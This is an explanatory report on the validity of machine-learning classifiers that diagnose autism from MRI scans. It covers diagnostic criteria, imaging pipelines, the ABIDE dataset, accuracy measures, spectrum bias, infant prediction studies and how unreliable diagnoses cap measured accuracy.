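# Validity of AI-assisted diagnosis of autism from brain imaging: what would be needed before such tools could support clinical decisions

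## How autism is diagnosed and how a brain-scan classifier works

Autism spectrum disorder (autism) is a condition of brain development. Autistic people communicate and relate to others differently from most people, and they tend towards repetitive behaviour, intense interests or unusual reactions to sound, touch and other sensations. *The diagnosis of ASD with MRI* (Schielen, Pilmeyer and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that one in every hundred people worldwide is autistic.

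Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and life history, because no laboratory test for it exists. Many researchers have tried to develop a test using brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They use machine learning to train a model, called a classifier, to tell scans of autistic people from scans of non-autistic people. The classifier gives each scan a score, and a chosen cut-off determines whether that score counts as "autism" or "not autism". Published accuracies range from about two thirds to above 95%.

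### The clinical diagnosis

Most of the research uses the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic criteria, which since 2013 have been in the fifth edition of its manual, the DSM-5. A person must have difficulty with all three of the following: the give and take of conversation and shared feeling; eye contact, gesture and other non-verbal signals; and making or understanding relationships. The person must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually narrow or intense interests, and over- or under-reaction to sensations. The symptoms must go back to early development, impair daily life, and not be better explained by intellectual disability or general developmental delay.

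Symptoms count "currently or by history", so a clinician may diagnose a teenager partly on what a parent remembers of the child at age four. The two-out-of-four rule also means that two autistic people may have no repetitive symptom in common. One may have repetitive movements and rigid routines, while the other has intense interests and a strong aversion to loud noise. A brain-scan marker of autism would have to be present in both.

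*Identification, Evaluation, and Management of Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a clinical report by Hyman, Levy and Myers published by the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) in January 2020, describes how clinicians gather evidence for a diagnosis. Two instruments appear throughout the research literature. The ADI-R (Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised) is a long, semi-structured interview with a parent about the child's development. The ADOS-2 (Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition) is a 30 to 45 minute session in which a specially trained examiner sets up social situations and scores what the person does, with separate modules for ages from toddler to adult. Neither instrument is enough to make the diagnosis. Hyman and colleagues regard the trained clinician's own weighing of history and observation as the critical step. They report that the ADOS-2 and two other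 common measures rate children similarly in only about half of identified cases.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS), recommends that a team assess children for autism. Under NICE's *Autism spectrum disorder in under 19s* (2011), the core members are a paediatrician or child psychiatrist, a speech and language therapist, and a psychologist. They take a developmental history, ask about life at home and at school, observe the child and carry out a physical examination. They then consider many other possible explanations for the behaviour, including language disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anxiety, attachment disorders, deafness and maltreatment. Besides deciding whether the child has autism, they check for conditions that occur alongside it and write a profile of the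 child's strengths and needs that others can use to plan support.

NICE tells teams never to rely on a single autism-specific tool. It warns that some diagnoses will stay uncertain, particularly in children under two, older teenagers, and those whose early history nobody can supply. The guideline is old, but NICE's June 2021 review found no new evidence that affected the recommendations.

An assessment of this kind takes several skilled people a good deal of time, and there are too few of them. NICE recommends that the assessment start within three months of referral. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) reports that 294,792 patients had an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026, 15% more than a year earlier. About nine in ten had waited longer than the recommended 13 weeks, and in some areas the average wait was as long as three years. The charity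 attributes the growth to better understanding of autism and overdue recognition of people whom services used to miss, especially women and girls. SocialCareToday's *National guidance needed to improve ADHD and autism care* (2026) reports a warning from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, Paula Sussex, that NHS commissioning, the system for planning and buying services, is struggling to keep pace with demand.

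### What guidelines say about MRI

Current guidelines give MRI no routine part in diagnosing autism. NICE advises against routine neuroimaging to diagnose adults. For under-19s, it advises against routine medical investigations of any kind. The only two it names to consider in individual cases are genetic tests and electroencephalography (a recording of the brain's electrical activity, for suspected epilepsy).

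Doctors sometimes order an MRI scan for an autistic child, but to look for something other than autism. Hyman and colleagues list the reasons as an atypical loss of skills, an unusually small or large head, seizures, signs of a genetic disorder that affects the brain, or an abnormal neurological examination. Without such a reason, they write, a scan is seldom useful, because incidental findings are common but rarely explain the autism or call for treatment. They also report that no specific abnormality is more frequent in autism than in other neurodevelopmental disorders. They still think imaging research may lead to useful clinical applications. AAP reports expire after five years unless the academy reaffirms or revises them, and theirs reached that age in January 2025. The AAP's current page for pediatricians describes the same process, with screening of every child at 18 and 24 months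 and then referral to a clinician experienced in diagnosis.

The AAP's remarks about abnormalities concern clinical findings that a radiologist would report. A classifier combines thousands of small statistical differences that no radiologist could see, so the absence of a visible abnormality does not show that a classifier must fail. The guidelines also mean that most people who come for an autism assessment have no MRI on file, so anyone who wanted to use a classifier would have to order a scan.

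### What the scans measure

This research uses three kinds of MRI. Structural MRI shows anatomy, from which software can calculate the volume of each brain region and the thickness and surface area of the cortex (the folded outer layer). Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) gave these anatomical measurements to the data scientists who entered the competition described in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*. Diffusion MRI tracks how water moves through tissue. Water travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the scan gives an indirect picture of the brain's wiring.

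Functional MRI tracks brain activity over time indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one area become more active, blood carrying more oxygen flows there a few seconds later, which slightly changes the MRI signal. In a resting-state scan the person lies still without doing a task, which suits young children and people who would struggle to follow instructions. Researchers use these scans to measure functional connectivity, which is how strongly the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. Two regions can have strong functional connectivity without any direct fibre between them, for instance because a third region influences both.

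Most experiments in the field use resting-state scans. Of the 159 experiments that Schielen and colleagues pooled, 74.8% used resting-state functional MRI, 13.8% structural MRI and 3.1% diffusion MRI, and 8.2% combined several kinds of scan.

### From a scan to a score

Suppose a 14-year-old lies in the scanner for six minutes while it records an image of the whole brain every two seconds, producing 180 images. *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data* (Abraham, Milham and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail how data like these are processed, and most pipelines follow similar steps.

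Software first cleans the images. Because people move slightly during a scan, it shifts and rotates each image until all 180 line up. Movement also disturbs the signal in ways that realignment does not correct, so Abraham and colleagues calculated 24 quantities from the estimated head movements and subtracted the part of the signal that varied with them. They did the same for slow drift in the scanner and for fluctuations due to breathing and heartbeat. Software then warps the brain to fit a standard template, so that a given location corresponds to the same place in everyone.

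The next step is to divide the brain into regions using an atlas, a map with agreed borders. One popular atlas has 116 regions. The software averages the signal within each region, which leaves 116 curves with 180 points each, and then takes the regions two at a time and calculates the correlation between their curves:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here xₜ and yₜ are the signals of the two regions in image t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the scan. The correlation r is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Each of the 116 regions pairs with 115 others, and the pair A–B is the same as the pair B–A, so there are 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 correlations. These are the only information the classifier receives about the 14-year-old.

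The estimates of these connections are noisy. Abraham and colleagues note that the scans in their dataset contain too few time points to estimate one person's pattern of connections reliably. To reduce the error, they used shrinkage, a statistical technique that pulls extreme estimates towards a simpler pattern.

The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each correlation by a positive or negative weight, then add up the results and a constant to get a score. For example, if a classifier used two correlations, 0.6 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the score would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the developers had set the cut-off at 0.5, the output would be "autism". Neural networks combine the correlations in more complicated ways, but they also produce a score and compare it with a cut-off.

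During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until autistic people in the training data mostly score above the cut-off and the others mostly below. With 6,670 numbers per person and perhaps 900 people, there are more measurements than people, so some set of weights will nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are assigned at random. Developers add a penalty on large weights, which helps, but success on the training data is still almost no evidence of how well the classifier will work on anyone else.

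Researchers can also build a classifier in many ways. Abraham and colleagues compared seven ways of drawing the regions, three measures of connectivity and three main types of classifier, which makes 63 possible pipelines, not counting finer settings. Traut and colleagues warn that even minor variations like these can produce large differences in observed accuracy that are unlikely to reflect real improvements.

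### The dataset behind most of the results

Few laboratories can scan hundreds of autistic people, so most researchers use the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public pool of scans in two collections. Schielen and colleagues found that 88.1% of the 159 experiments they reviewed used it. Dozens of papers that seem to confirm one another therefore report models tested on many of the same people.

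The first collection, ABIDE I, has 1,112 participants from 17 sites, which pooled their scans after collecting them independently. Abraham and colleagues note that scanning and diagnostic protocols vary between sites. Uncoordinated projects can also differ in the ages and IQs they accept, participants' degree of impairment and treatment history, the other conditions they allow, and whether people keep their eyes open in the scanner. The comparison participants are usually healthy volunteers.

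Traut and colleagues count 2,156 people from 24 centres with the second collection added. They are aged 5 to 64, but half are younger than about 14. About 80% are male, and 97% have an IQ above 80. Clinicians at every site used the ADI or ADOS to support the diagnosis. The autistic and comparison groups are similar in size but not perfectly matched. Among the 1,150 ABIDE participants whose data Traut and colleagues gave to competitors, 14% of the autistic group and 25% of the comparison group were female, and the groups' average IQs were 106 and 113, respectively.

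Researchers rarely use every participant in ABIDE. Abraham and colleagues kept 871 of the 1,112 people in ABIDE I after three experts inspected the scans for large head movements, incomplete coverage of the brain and other faults. Other teams apply different rules, often without describing them fully, so two papers reporting results on ABIDE may have used rather different groups of people.

### How researchers score a classifier

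The usual measures are easiest to follow on a small table. Imagine 100 people, 20 of them autistic according to expert clinicians and 80 not, and a classifier that gives these results:

| Classifier's output | Autistic (20) | Not autistic (80) |
|---|---|---|
| "Autism" | 14 | 8 |
| "Not autism" | 6 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic people whom the test classifies as autistic, here 14 / 20 = 70%. Specificity is the share of non-autistic people whom it classifies as non-autistic, here 72 / 80 = 90%. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here (14 + 72) / 100 = 86%.

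Plain accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. A useless classifier that labelled everyone "not autism" would be correct for 80 people in 100, an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. It is (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% for the classifier in the table and (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50% for the useless one, the same as guessing.

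These figures depend on the cut-off. If the developers lowered it, the classifier might flag 18 of the 20 autistic people but clear only 56 of the 80 others, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would miss 2 autistic people instead of 6, but false alarms would rise from 8 to 24. Each person's score and the balanced accuracy would stay the same.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic one. The 100 people form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the autistic person has the higher score in 1,376 of them, the AUC is 1,376 / 1,600 = 0.86. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, clinics need a cut-off, and a good AUC does not guarantee that there is a cut-off with an acceptable mix of errors.

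All of these measures also depend on who is tested. In cross-validation, researchers train the classifier on part of a dataset, test it on the rest, and repeat with different parts until everyone has been in a test group. In leave-one-site-out testing, each test group is everyone from one scanning site, so the classifier is tested on a scanner and recruitment policy that were not represented in its training data. In external validation, researchers test the finished classifier, without changing it, on people whose data were collected separately from the training data.

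Abraham and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on ABIDE. For ordinary cross-validation, they split the participants at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and kept each site's share the same in both parts. For the second, they held out entire sites, which they argue is closer to clinical use because nobody can collect training data from every hospital in advance. This is still an easier test than external validation, because researchers who have worked with ABIDE for years know the held-out sites and may have chosen methods that happen to suit those sites.

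### Four meanings of "accurate"

Someone who asks whether a brain-scan classifier for autism is accurate may mean any of four questions. One is whether it gives the right answer on the dataset its developers used. Cross-validation is meant to test this, and most published accuracy percentages measure only this, provided that no information about the test cases leaked into training.

A hospital thinking of buying the tool wants to know whether it gives the right answer on a different scanner and with patients referred by local doctors. Only data collected separately from ABIDE can show this, however high the tool's accuracy on ABIDE.

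Parents who receive a scan result want to know whether it is right about their child. Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot tell them, because these measure how often the classifier is right among people already known to be autistic or non-autistic, respectively. The parents need the probability that their child is autistic given the result, which also depends on how common autism is among the children scanned.

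The final question is whether using the tool improves care. A classifier could perform well at every hospital and give every child a reliable probability of autism without shortening anyone's wait, if every child still needed the same assessment by the same team.

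## What the tool would be used for, and on whom

The intended use of a test specifies who takes it, at what point in their care, and which decision follows from the result. The same score from the same scan might be reliable enough to help a clinic choose which child to see first, yet far too unreliable to use in telling parents that their child is autistic. Any claim that a classifier is valid should therefore specify the intended use.

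*Does the current state of biomarker discovery in autism reflect the limits* (Loth, 2023) describes how a working group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health sorts biomarkers (measurable biological characteristics) by their "contexts of use". A likelihood biomarker gives early warning of a condition, possibly before any behavioural sign. A diagnostic biomarker makes a diagnosis more objective. Other biomarkers predict how a person will develop without treatment, or who will benefit from a particular treatment. Most classifiers trained on ABIDE are candidates for diagnostic biomarkers, and their results provide little evidence on whether a scan could give early warning.

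### Four possible uses

| Use | Who has the scan | When | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Every child of a given age | Before anyone is concerned | Whether to refer the child for assessment |
| Ordering a waiting list | Everyone referred for assessment | During the wait | Whom the team sees first |
| Uncertain cases | People whose assessment left doubt | After the assessment | Whether to diagnose autism |
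| Infant prediction | Babies with an autistic older sibling | In the first year | Whether to offer early support or a place in a trial |

Screening requires a very low rate of false alarms, because nearly everyone screened is not autistic. If 2 children in 100 are autistic and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces more than twice as many false alarms as there are autistic children. No scan-based classifier has come near the accuracy needed to screen the general population. *Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Zeevi, Acosta-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which recruited 11,868 American children aged 9 and 10 from the general population. It combined structural, diffusion and functional scans with data on sleep, growth and early development, and compared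 each autistic child with a non-autistic child of similar age, sex and ethnicity. The combined model's AUC was 0.68, and models that used only one kind of data did worse.

In that study, parents had reported an autism diagnosis for 201 children. After Zeevi and colleagues removed children with incomplete data, poor scans or a history of head injury, 118 of the 201 (59%) remained, compared with 72% of the other children. A screening programme would have to decide what to do about the children it could not score, and autistic children would be over-represented among them.

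Errors matter less when the tool is used to order a waiting list, because everyone still gets a full assessment. A wrong score could delay that assessment but would not by itself produce a wrong diagnosis. The delay could be considerable, though, since an autistic child with a low score might wait even longer than the average, which is three years in some places. The classifier would also have to improve on the referral letter and any questionnaires the clinic already has, among children who all have some difficulty. The health service would have to scan everyone in the queue, which in England means nearly 295,000 people.

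Of the possible uses, helping a specialist with an uncertain case needs the fewest scans, but the evidence for it is the hardest to get. A classifier would have to be right about the toddlers, older teenagers and others whose diagnosis remains in doubt, and its accuracy in clear-cut cases is a poor guide to its accuracy in these. Because these people have no confident diagnosis at the time of the scan, researchers would have to follow them for months or years, until the diagnosis became clear, to check the classifier's result.

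### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias distorts measured accuracy when the people in a study differ from those who would take the test in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* traces it to the case-control design, in which researchers recruit patients and comparison participants separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the comparison participants "the healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The paper cites Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 accuracy studies, which found that case-control studies overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. This ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into a single number. With a threefold overestimate, a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 70% would appear to have about 80% of each.

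ABIDE is a case-control dataset of autistic people and healthy volunteers, and neither group resembles a clinic's patients. Few of the autistic participants have an intellectual disability. Loth notes that many imaging studies of the period also excluded autistic people who had ADHD. Schielen and colleagues included only studies that separated autistic people from healthy controls, so their pooled accuracy applies only to that comparison.

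Almost all the non-autistic children at an autism clinic have some other condition, such as ADHD, a language disorder, an intellectual disability or anxiety, and a few teenagers have early psychosis. Many autistic patients have these conditions too. Loth cites estimates that 28 to 53% of autistic children meet the criteria for ADHD, and that 42% of autistic adults have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. Before the DSM-5, clinicians could not diagnose autism and ADHD in the same person. Now they often have to decide whether a child has ADHD alone or ADHD with autism, and a classifier trained on healthy volunteers and autistic people without ADHD has not been trained on either group.

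An invented example shows how much this could matter. The classifier in the previous section's table cleared 72 of 80 non-autistic people, a specificity of 90%. Suppose that a clinic also sees 80 non-autistic children, but 60 of them have another condition, and the classifier clears only 60% of those. If it still clears 90% of the other 20, it clears 36 + 18 = 54 of the 80 children. With the same classifier and cut-off, the specificity has fallen to 68% and the false alarms have risen from 8 to 26.

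A test's sensitivity and specificity normally vary somewhat between groups of patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call this variation a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias when it also changes how far a result should shift a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease. Among 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, age, clinical setting and infection with human papillomavirus all affected the test's sensitivity or specificity, but not all of them changed how far a result should shift that estimate. A developer can therefore tolerate some variation, but first has to measure it in the patients the tool is for.

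### Autism against other diagnoses

How well a test identifies autism can depend on the comparison group. *Evaluating Computerised Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI) for identifying autism-specific difficulties* tested a computerised score of how well children copied movements, with no brain scan. The AUC was 0.80 for separating autistic children from neurotypical children and 0.70 for separating them from children with ADHD. The second figure is still above chance (0.50), but by a third less.

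Fewer comparable experiments have used MRI. Alves, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Multiclass classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, describe a 2013 experiment in which a model sorted adolescents into autism, ADHD and typical development from structural scans. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, against 33% for guessing, and it correctly classified 63% of the autistic adolescents. They also cite a more recent experiment in which a model using functional scans was 66% accurate on the same three-way task.

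Alves and colleagues report an AUC near 0.98 for the three groups, using 120 people. However, all their autistic participants came from ABIDE, and all their participants with ADHD came from a different public collection, ADHD-200. Half of the typically developing group came from each. A model could therefore score well by detecting which collection a scan came from. Because the three groups were the same size, a model that labelled every ABIDE scan "autism" and every ADHD-200 scan "ADHD" would be right two times in three without any information about either condition. Alves and colleagues put both collections through the same cleaning steps to reduce such differences, but this does not guarantee that none remained.

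In *ADBrainNet*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the task to five classes: autism, three subtypes of ADHD, and neurotypical. They used the same two collections and argued that the scanner settings were similar enough to combine them. They held out whole sites for testing, which is good practice, but a held-out ABIDE site still contains no one recruited for ADHD. They also averaged each functional scan over time, which removes the fluctuations used to calculate functional connectivity and leaves an image whose brightness and distortion depend heavily on the scanner. A convincing experiment would recruit autistic people and people with ADHD at the same sites and scan them with the same protocol.

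Evidence is mixed on whether classifiers can tell autism from psychosis and other psychiatric conditions. The autism classifier in *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* also flagged 56% of people with schizophrenia and 33% of people with depression. However, the structural MRI classifiers in *Biomarker discovery using machine learning in the psychosis spectrum* separated schizophrenia from autism with 85% accuracy and schizophrenia from health with only 76%. Telling two diagnoses apart is therefore not always harder than telling a diagnosis from good health. Antipsychotic drugs, which most people with schizophrenia take, might account for some of the difference between the schizophrenia and autism groups. A classifier needs training or testing on the particular conditions found in the people it will be used on.

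The best existing material for such a test may be the Healthy Brain Network, a New York project that scans children and young people, most of whom have at least one psychiatric or learning diagnosis. So far its scans have produced conflicting signals about whether autism has a distinctive pattern:

- In *Delineating disorder-general and disorder-specific dimensions of psychopathology from functional brain networks*, autism was the only diagnosis with its own pattern of functional connectivity.
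- *Behaviour-correlated profiles of cerebellar-cerebral functional connectivity observed in independent neurodevelopmental disorder cohorts* combined the project's data with a Canadian cohort and found no clear distinction between diagnoses in the connections of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.
- *Shared pattern of impaired social communication and cognitive ability* examined brain structure. Poor social skills and lower cognitive ability went with differences in structure, but these links were common to many diagnoses.

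The first result gives some reason to hope that a classifier could pick out autism in a mixed clinic. But all the results describe associations across groups of children, and a real group association can still be too weak to classify an individual child.

### Are healthy volunteers a fair first step?

Developers can reply that early studies can reasonably use healthy volunteers, who are easy to recruit. If a classifier cannot separate autistic people from them, there is usually little point in trying it in a clinic. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of abstracts from a 2016 conference, test evaluation specialists Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues accept recruiting people with and without a condition separately for a test's very first evaluation, but advise against it as the main design afterwards. They had used this design themselves to evaluate hearing tests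 for children starting school, because hearing loss is so rare at that age.

Researchers in other fields follow this sequence openly. *Protocol for a case–control diagnostic accuracy study to develop diagnostic criteria* describes a plan to develop criteria for childhood psoriasis using separately recruited groups. It states that this design is expected to overstate accuracy and that studies in the intended setting must follow. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* recommends treating high AUCs as development estimates unless they come from the population the test is meant for.

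The reply is sound for a first step. Comparing autistic people with healthy volunteers can show that scans carry some information related to autism, and it lets researchers choose between methods using few resources. It cannot show how many children with ADHD or a language disorder a classifier would wrongly flag, or whether the classifier detects autism or something common to many developmental conditions. The field has also been on this step for a long time. The papers by Abraham and colleagues and by Yi and colleagues were published ten years apart, and the autistic participants in both come from ABIDE.

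### Predicting autism in infants

The case for scanning is strongest in babies who have an autistic older sibling. According to *Pre-symptomatic intervention for autism spectrum disorder (ASD)*, about 20% of these younger siblings are later diagnosed with autism, but in infancy their behaviour often looks the same as that of the other 80%. Behavioural measures have not been accurate enough to guide decisions about individual babies, and offering intensive support to every younger sibling would give it unnecessarily to four in five. A scan would therefore provide information that clinicians have no other good way to get, whereas with a ten-year-old, a specialist can observe the child and ask the parents about the early years.

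Sibling studies also avoid the worst of the spectrum bias in ABIDE. Researchers enrol the babies and scan them all in the same way before anyone knows who will be autistic. The comparison group is made up of the non-autistic children a clinic would need to tell apart from autistic children, including some with delays in language or movement.

The largest project of this kind is the Infant Brain Imaging Study (IBIS), a network of American research centres. Hazlett, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Early brain development in infants at high risk for autism spectrum disorder*, followed 318 babies with a high familial risk, 70 of whom met the criteria for autism at 24 months. The researchers trained a neural network on each baby's sex and on measurements from scans at 6 and 12 months: the volume inside the skull, and the surface area and thickness of the cortex in each region. Only 179 babies had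 usable scans at both ages, and 34 of these were autistic. In tenfold cross-validation, the network correctly identified 30 of the 34 (a sensitivity of 88%) and correctly classified 138 of the other 145 as not autistic (a specificity of 95%). Of the 37 babies it flagged, 30 (81%) received a diagnosis.

These figures are impressive, but they rest on 34 autistic children, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 73% to 95%. The differences between the groups were also modest. Among high-risk infants with a full set of scans, total cortical surface area at 12 months differed between the autistic and non-autistic groups by 0.41 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 for that measurement alone. A network that combines many regions can do much better than one total, but a gap this wide is a good reason to test the finished network on new babies.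 Hazlett and colleagues said that the algorithm needed replication before being considered for clinical use, since false predictions could harm families. They also did not know whether the brain differences were specific to autism.

The second IBIS result of that year used functional connectivity and needed only one scan. *Functional neuroimaging of high-risk 6-month-old infants* (2017) reports scans of 59 infants, 11 of whom later received an autism diagnosis. The classifier identified 9 of the 11 and wrongly flagged none of the other 48. Because so few of the infants were autistic, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 48% to 97%. Both results came from the same research network, so they do not independently confirm each other.

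The IBIS team has since reported an even higher figure, but for a different task. In *Brain functional connectivity correlates of autism diagnosis and familial liability in 24-month-olds*, Pruett, Todorov and colleagues (2025) scanned children at 24 months, the age of diagnosis, so their classifier detected autism rather than predicting it. It separated 22 autistic children from 87 non-autistic siblings with 99.1% accuracy, with one false alarm. The classifier had more than 26,000 connections to choose from and only 109 children to learn from, and Pruett and colleagues agree that the result is probably optimistic. When they shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times, they could not produce a similarly good classifier, which is fair evidence of some real relationship between connectivity and diagnosis in these children but does not show that 99% accuracy would hold up in others.

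They also tested the fixed classifier on 26 non-autistic children it had not trained on, none with a close family history of autism, and it labelled all 26 correctly. A program that always answered "not autism" would have done equally well, so this test does not measure sensitivity. Even for specificity, 26 correct out of 26 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

A true replication would apply the 2017 methods, unchanged, to new babies. Pruett and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they were recruiting 250 more high-likelihood infants, that the pandemic had delayed them, and that they hoped to test for replication "in several years". Other recent work from the network uses the original families. For example, *Extra-axial cerebrospinal fluid volumes from 6 to 24 months of age* reports on 239 of the children, followed to an average age of ten, and relates fluid around the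 infant brain to later planning and self-control. Following children this long could show whether some who had no diagnosis at 24 months received one later, which would change the accuracy of the original predictions.

The new cohort of 250 may yield few usable scans of autistic children. If one in five develops autism, there will be about 50 autistic children. Babies have to be scanned asleep, because movement ruins the images and sedation is hard to justify without a medical need. *Caregiver perspectives on participation in pediatric neuroimaging research* (Olson, Thellman and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of roughly 50 to 60% for infants and toddlers. At that rate, 25 to 30 autistic children would have a usable scan at any one age, about as many as in the 2017 study. The replication could show that the tool fails badly, but its estimate of sensitivity would still be imprecise.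 A clinic would also have no prediction to offer for many of the babies it tried to scan.

Researchers have also studied scans taken before birth. *Fetal MRI reveals altered prenatal cortical surface area* (Gondova, Saucedo Olvera and colleagues, 2026) compared scans of 15 fetuses who later received an autism diagnosis with scans of 60 typically developing fetuses, and found about 7.7% less cortical surface area in the autism group. This difference between group averages does not predict whether any one child will be diagnosed. Spectrum bias is again a problem, because doctors had ordered the autism group's scans over a concern during pregnancy, while the comparison scans came from research volunteers under a standard protocol. The difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for image quality.

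A more confident review, *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction* (Gkintoni, Panagioti and colleagues, 2025), covered 146 studies, reported classifier accuracies of 85 to 99%, and identified 9 to 12 months as a critical window for detection. The accuracy range covers studies with very different participants and methods, including many that used electrical recordings instead of MRI, so it does not estimate how well a scan predicts autism in a baby.

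Even if the findings were replicated, they would apply to few families. Most autistic children do not have an autistic older sibling, and Hazlett and colleagues state that their findings do not apply directly to children without a known family risk. It is also unclear what a clinic would do after a positive result. Pruett and colleagues envisage using a scan at six months to select infants for randomised trials of interventions that researchers have yet to develop. This use would require less accuracy than diagnosis. If 81% of the selected babies developed autism, compared with 20% of all younger siblings, a trial could include the same number of autistic children with about a quarter of the participants. The families of the other 19% would have agreed to take part knowing that the prediction might be wrong.

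## How accurate a scan could be: unreliable diagnoses and small brain differences

Even in a study that recruits the right people, two things limit how accurate a classifier can be. Researchers score it against clinicians' diagnoses, some of which are wrong. It also has to rely on brain differences between autistic and non-autistic people, and these are small on average.

### How often clinicians agree

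Before the DSM-5 appeared, researchers tested how reliably clinicians could apply its criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes the design. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers kept people with several conditions or an unclear presentation, whom earlier trials had often excluded. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

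κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. In the DSM-5 field trials it was 0.69 for autism, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.79, and 0.28 for major depression. The researchers rated values from 0.60 to 0.79 as very good. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* notes that the trials included no children under six, so they don't show how well clinicians agree at the age when many families first seek an assessment.

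If half the patients are autistic, a kappa of 0.69 means that two clinicians disagree about roughly one patient in six. They would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.69 corresponds to agreement on about 84.5% of patients.

Smaller studies of young children also found disagreement. *Autism in Preschoolers* (Westman Andersson, Miniscalco and Gillberg, 2013) compared individual clinicians' judgements of 34 children aged two to three with the team's final diagnosis. Agreement was only moderate, and worse for girls. Some clinicians matched the final diagnosis well and others poorly. In *Mid‐childhood autism sibling recurrence in infants with a family history of autism*, researchers diagnosed autism in 59 children with an autistic relative, but only 37 also had a diagnosis from a local clinic. Some of the other 22 may never have been assessed outside the research, so the actual disagreement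 may be smaller.

Expert centres can also apply the same diagnostic labels differently. *A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (2012), by Catherine Lord and colleagues, examined how 12 university sites assigned the three diagnoses then in the DSM-IV: autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, and a residual category for people who did not fully fit either. Psychiatric News reported that sites differed significantly in the labels they gave, how much weight they put on features such as verbal IQ, and where they drew the cut-offs. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Diagnoses of Autism Spectrum Disorders Vary Widely Across Clinics*, diagnostic test scores were a better guide than these labels to who had autism and would continue to have it.

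Lord's result concerns boundaries within the spectrum, which the DSM-5 removed by merging the three diagnoses. It does not show that the sites disagreed about who was autistic. But the same differences in how sites weighted information and set cut-offs could also affect who is diagnosed as autistic, and a classifier trained on pooled data would learn from labels that reflect differences between sites, not just between participants.

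### What wrong diagnoses do to measured accuracy

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose a patient correctly with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability r² + (1 − r)². If they agree on 84.5% of patients, r is about 91.5%.

Now replace one clinician with a classifier that is right with probability a. Its output matches the diagnosis when both are right or both are wrong, so:

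measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

| Diagnoses that are right | Classifier right 80% of the time | Classifier right 90% of the time | Classifier always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 98% | 79% | 88% | 98% |

A flawless classifier would have a measured accuracy of only r, the share of diagnoses that are correct, because researchers count it as wrong whenever the clinician made a mistake. A measured accuracy of 98% therefore requires at least 98% of the diagnoses to be correct. One research team has reported an accuracy of 98.2%. Even if 99% of the diagnoses were correct, a classifier would have to be right 99.2% of the time to reach that figure.

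By the same formula, a classifier that scores 70% against diagnoses that are 91.5% right has a true accuracy of about 74%. Errors in the diagnoses can make a very good classifier hard to distinguish from a perfect one, but they cannot explain why many classifiers get nearly a third of people wrong.

The 91.5% figure comes from patients in ordinary clinics and is probably too low for ABIDE, which compares people with well-supported diagnoses to healthy volunteers. If 4% of the autistic group and 1% of the comparison group were mislabeled, r would be 97.5%. By this formula, 98% accuracy on ABIDE is suspicious but not impossible. The ceiling would be lower in a clinic where many children have overlapping conditions.

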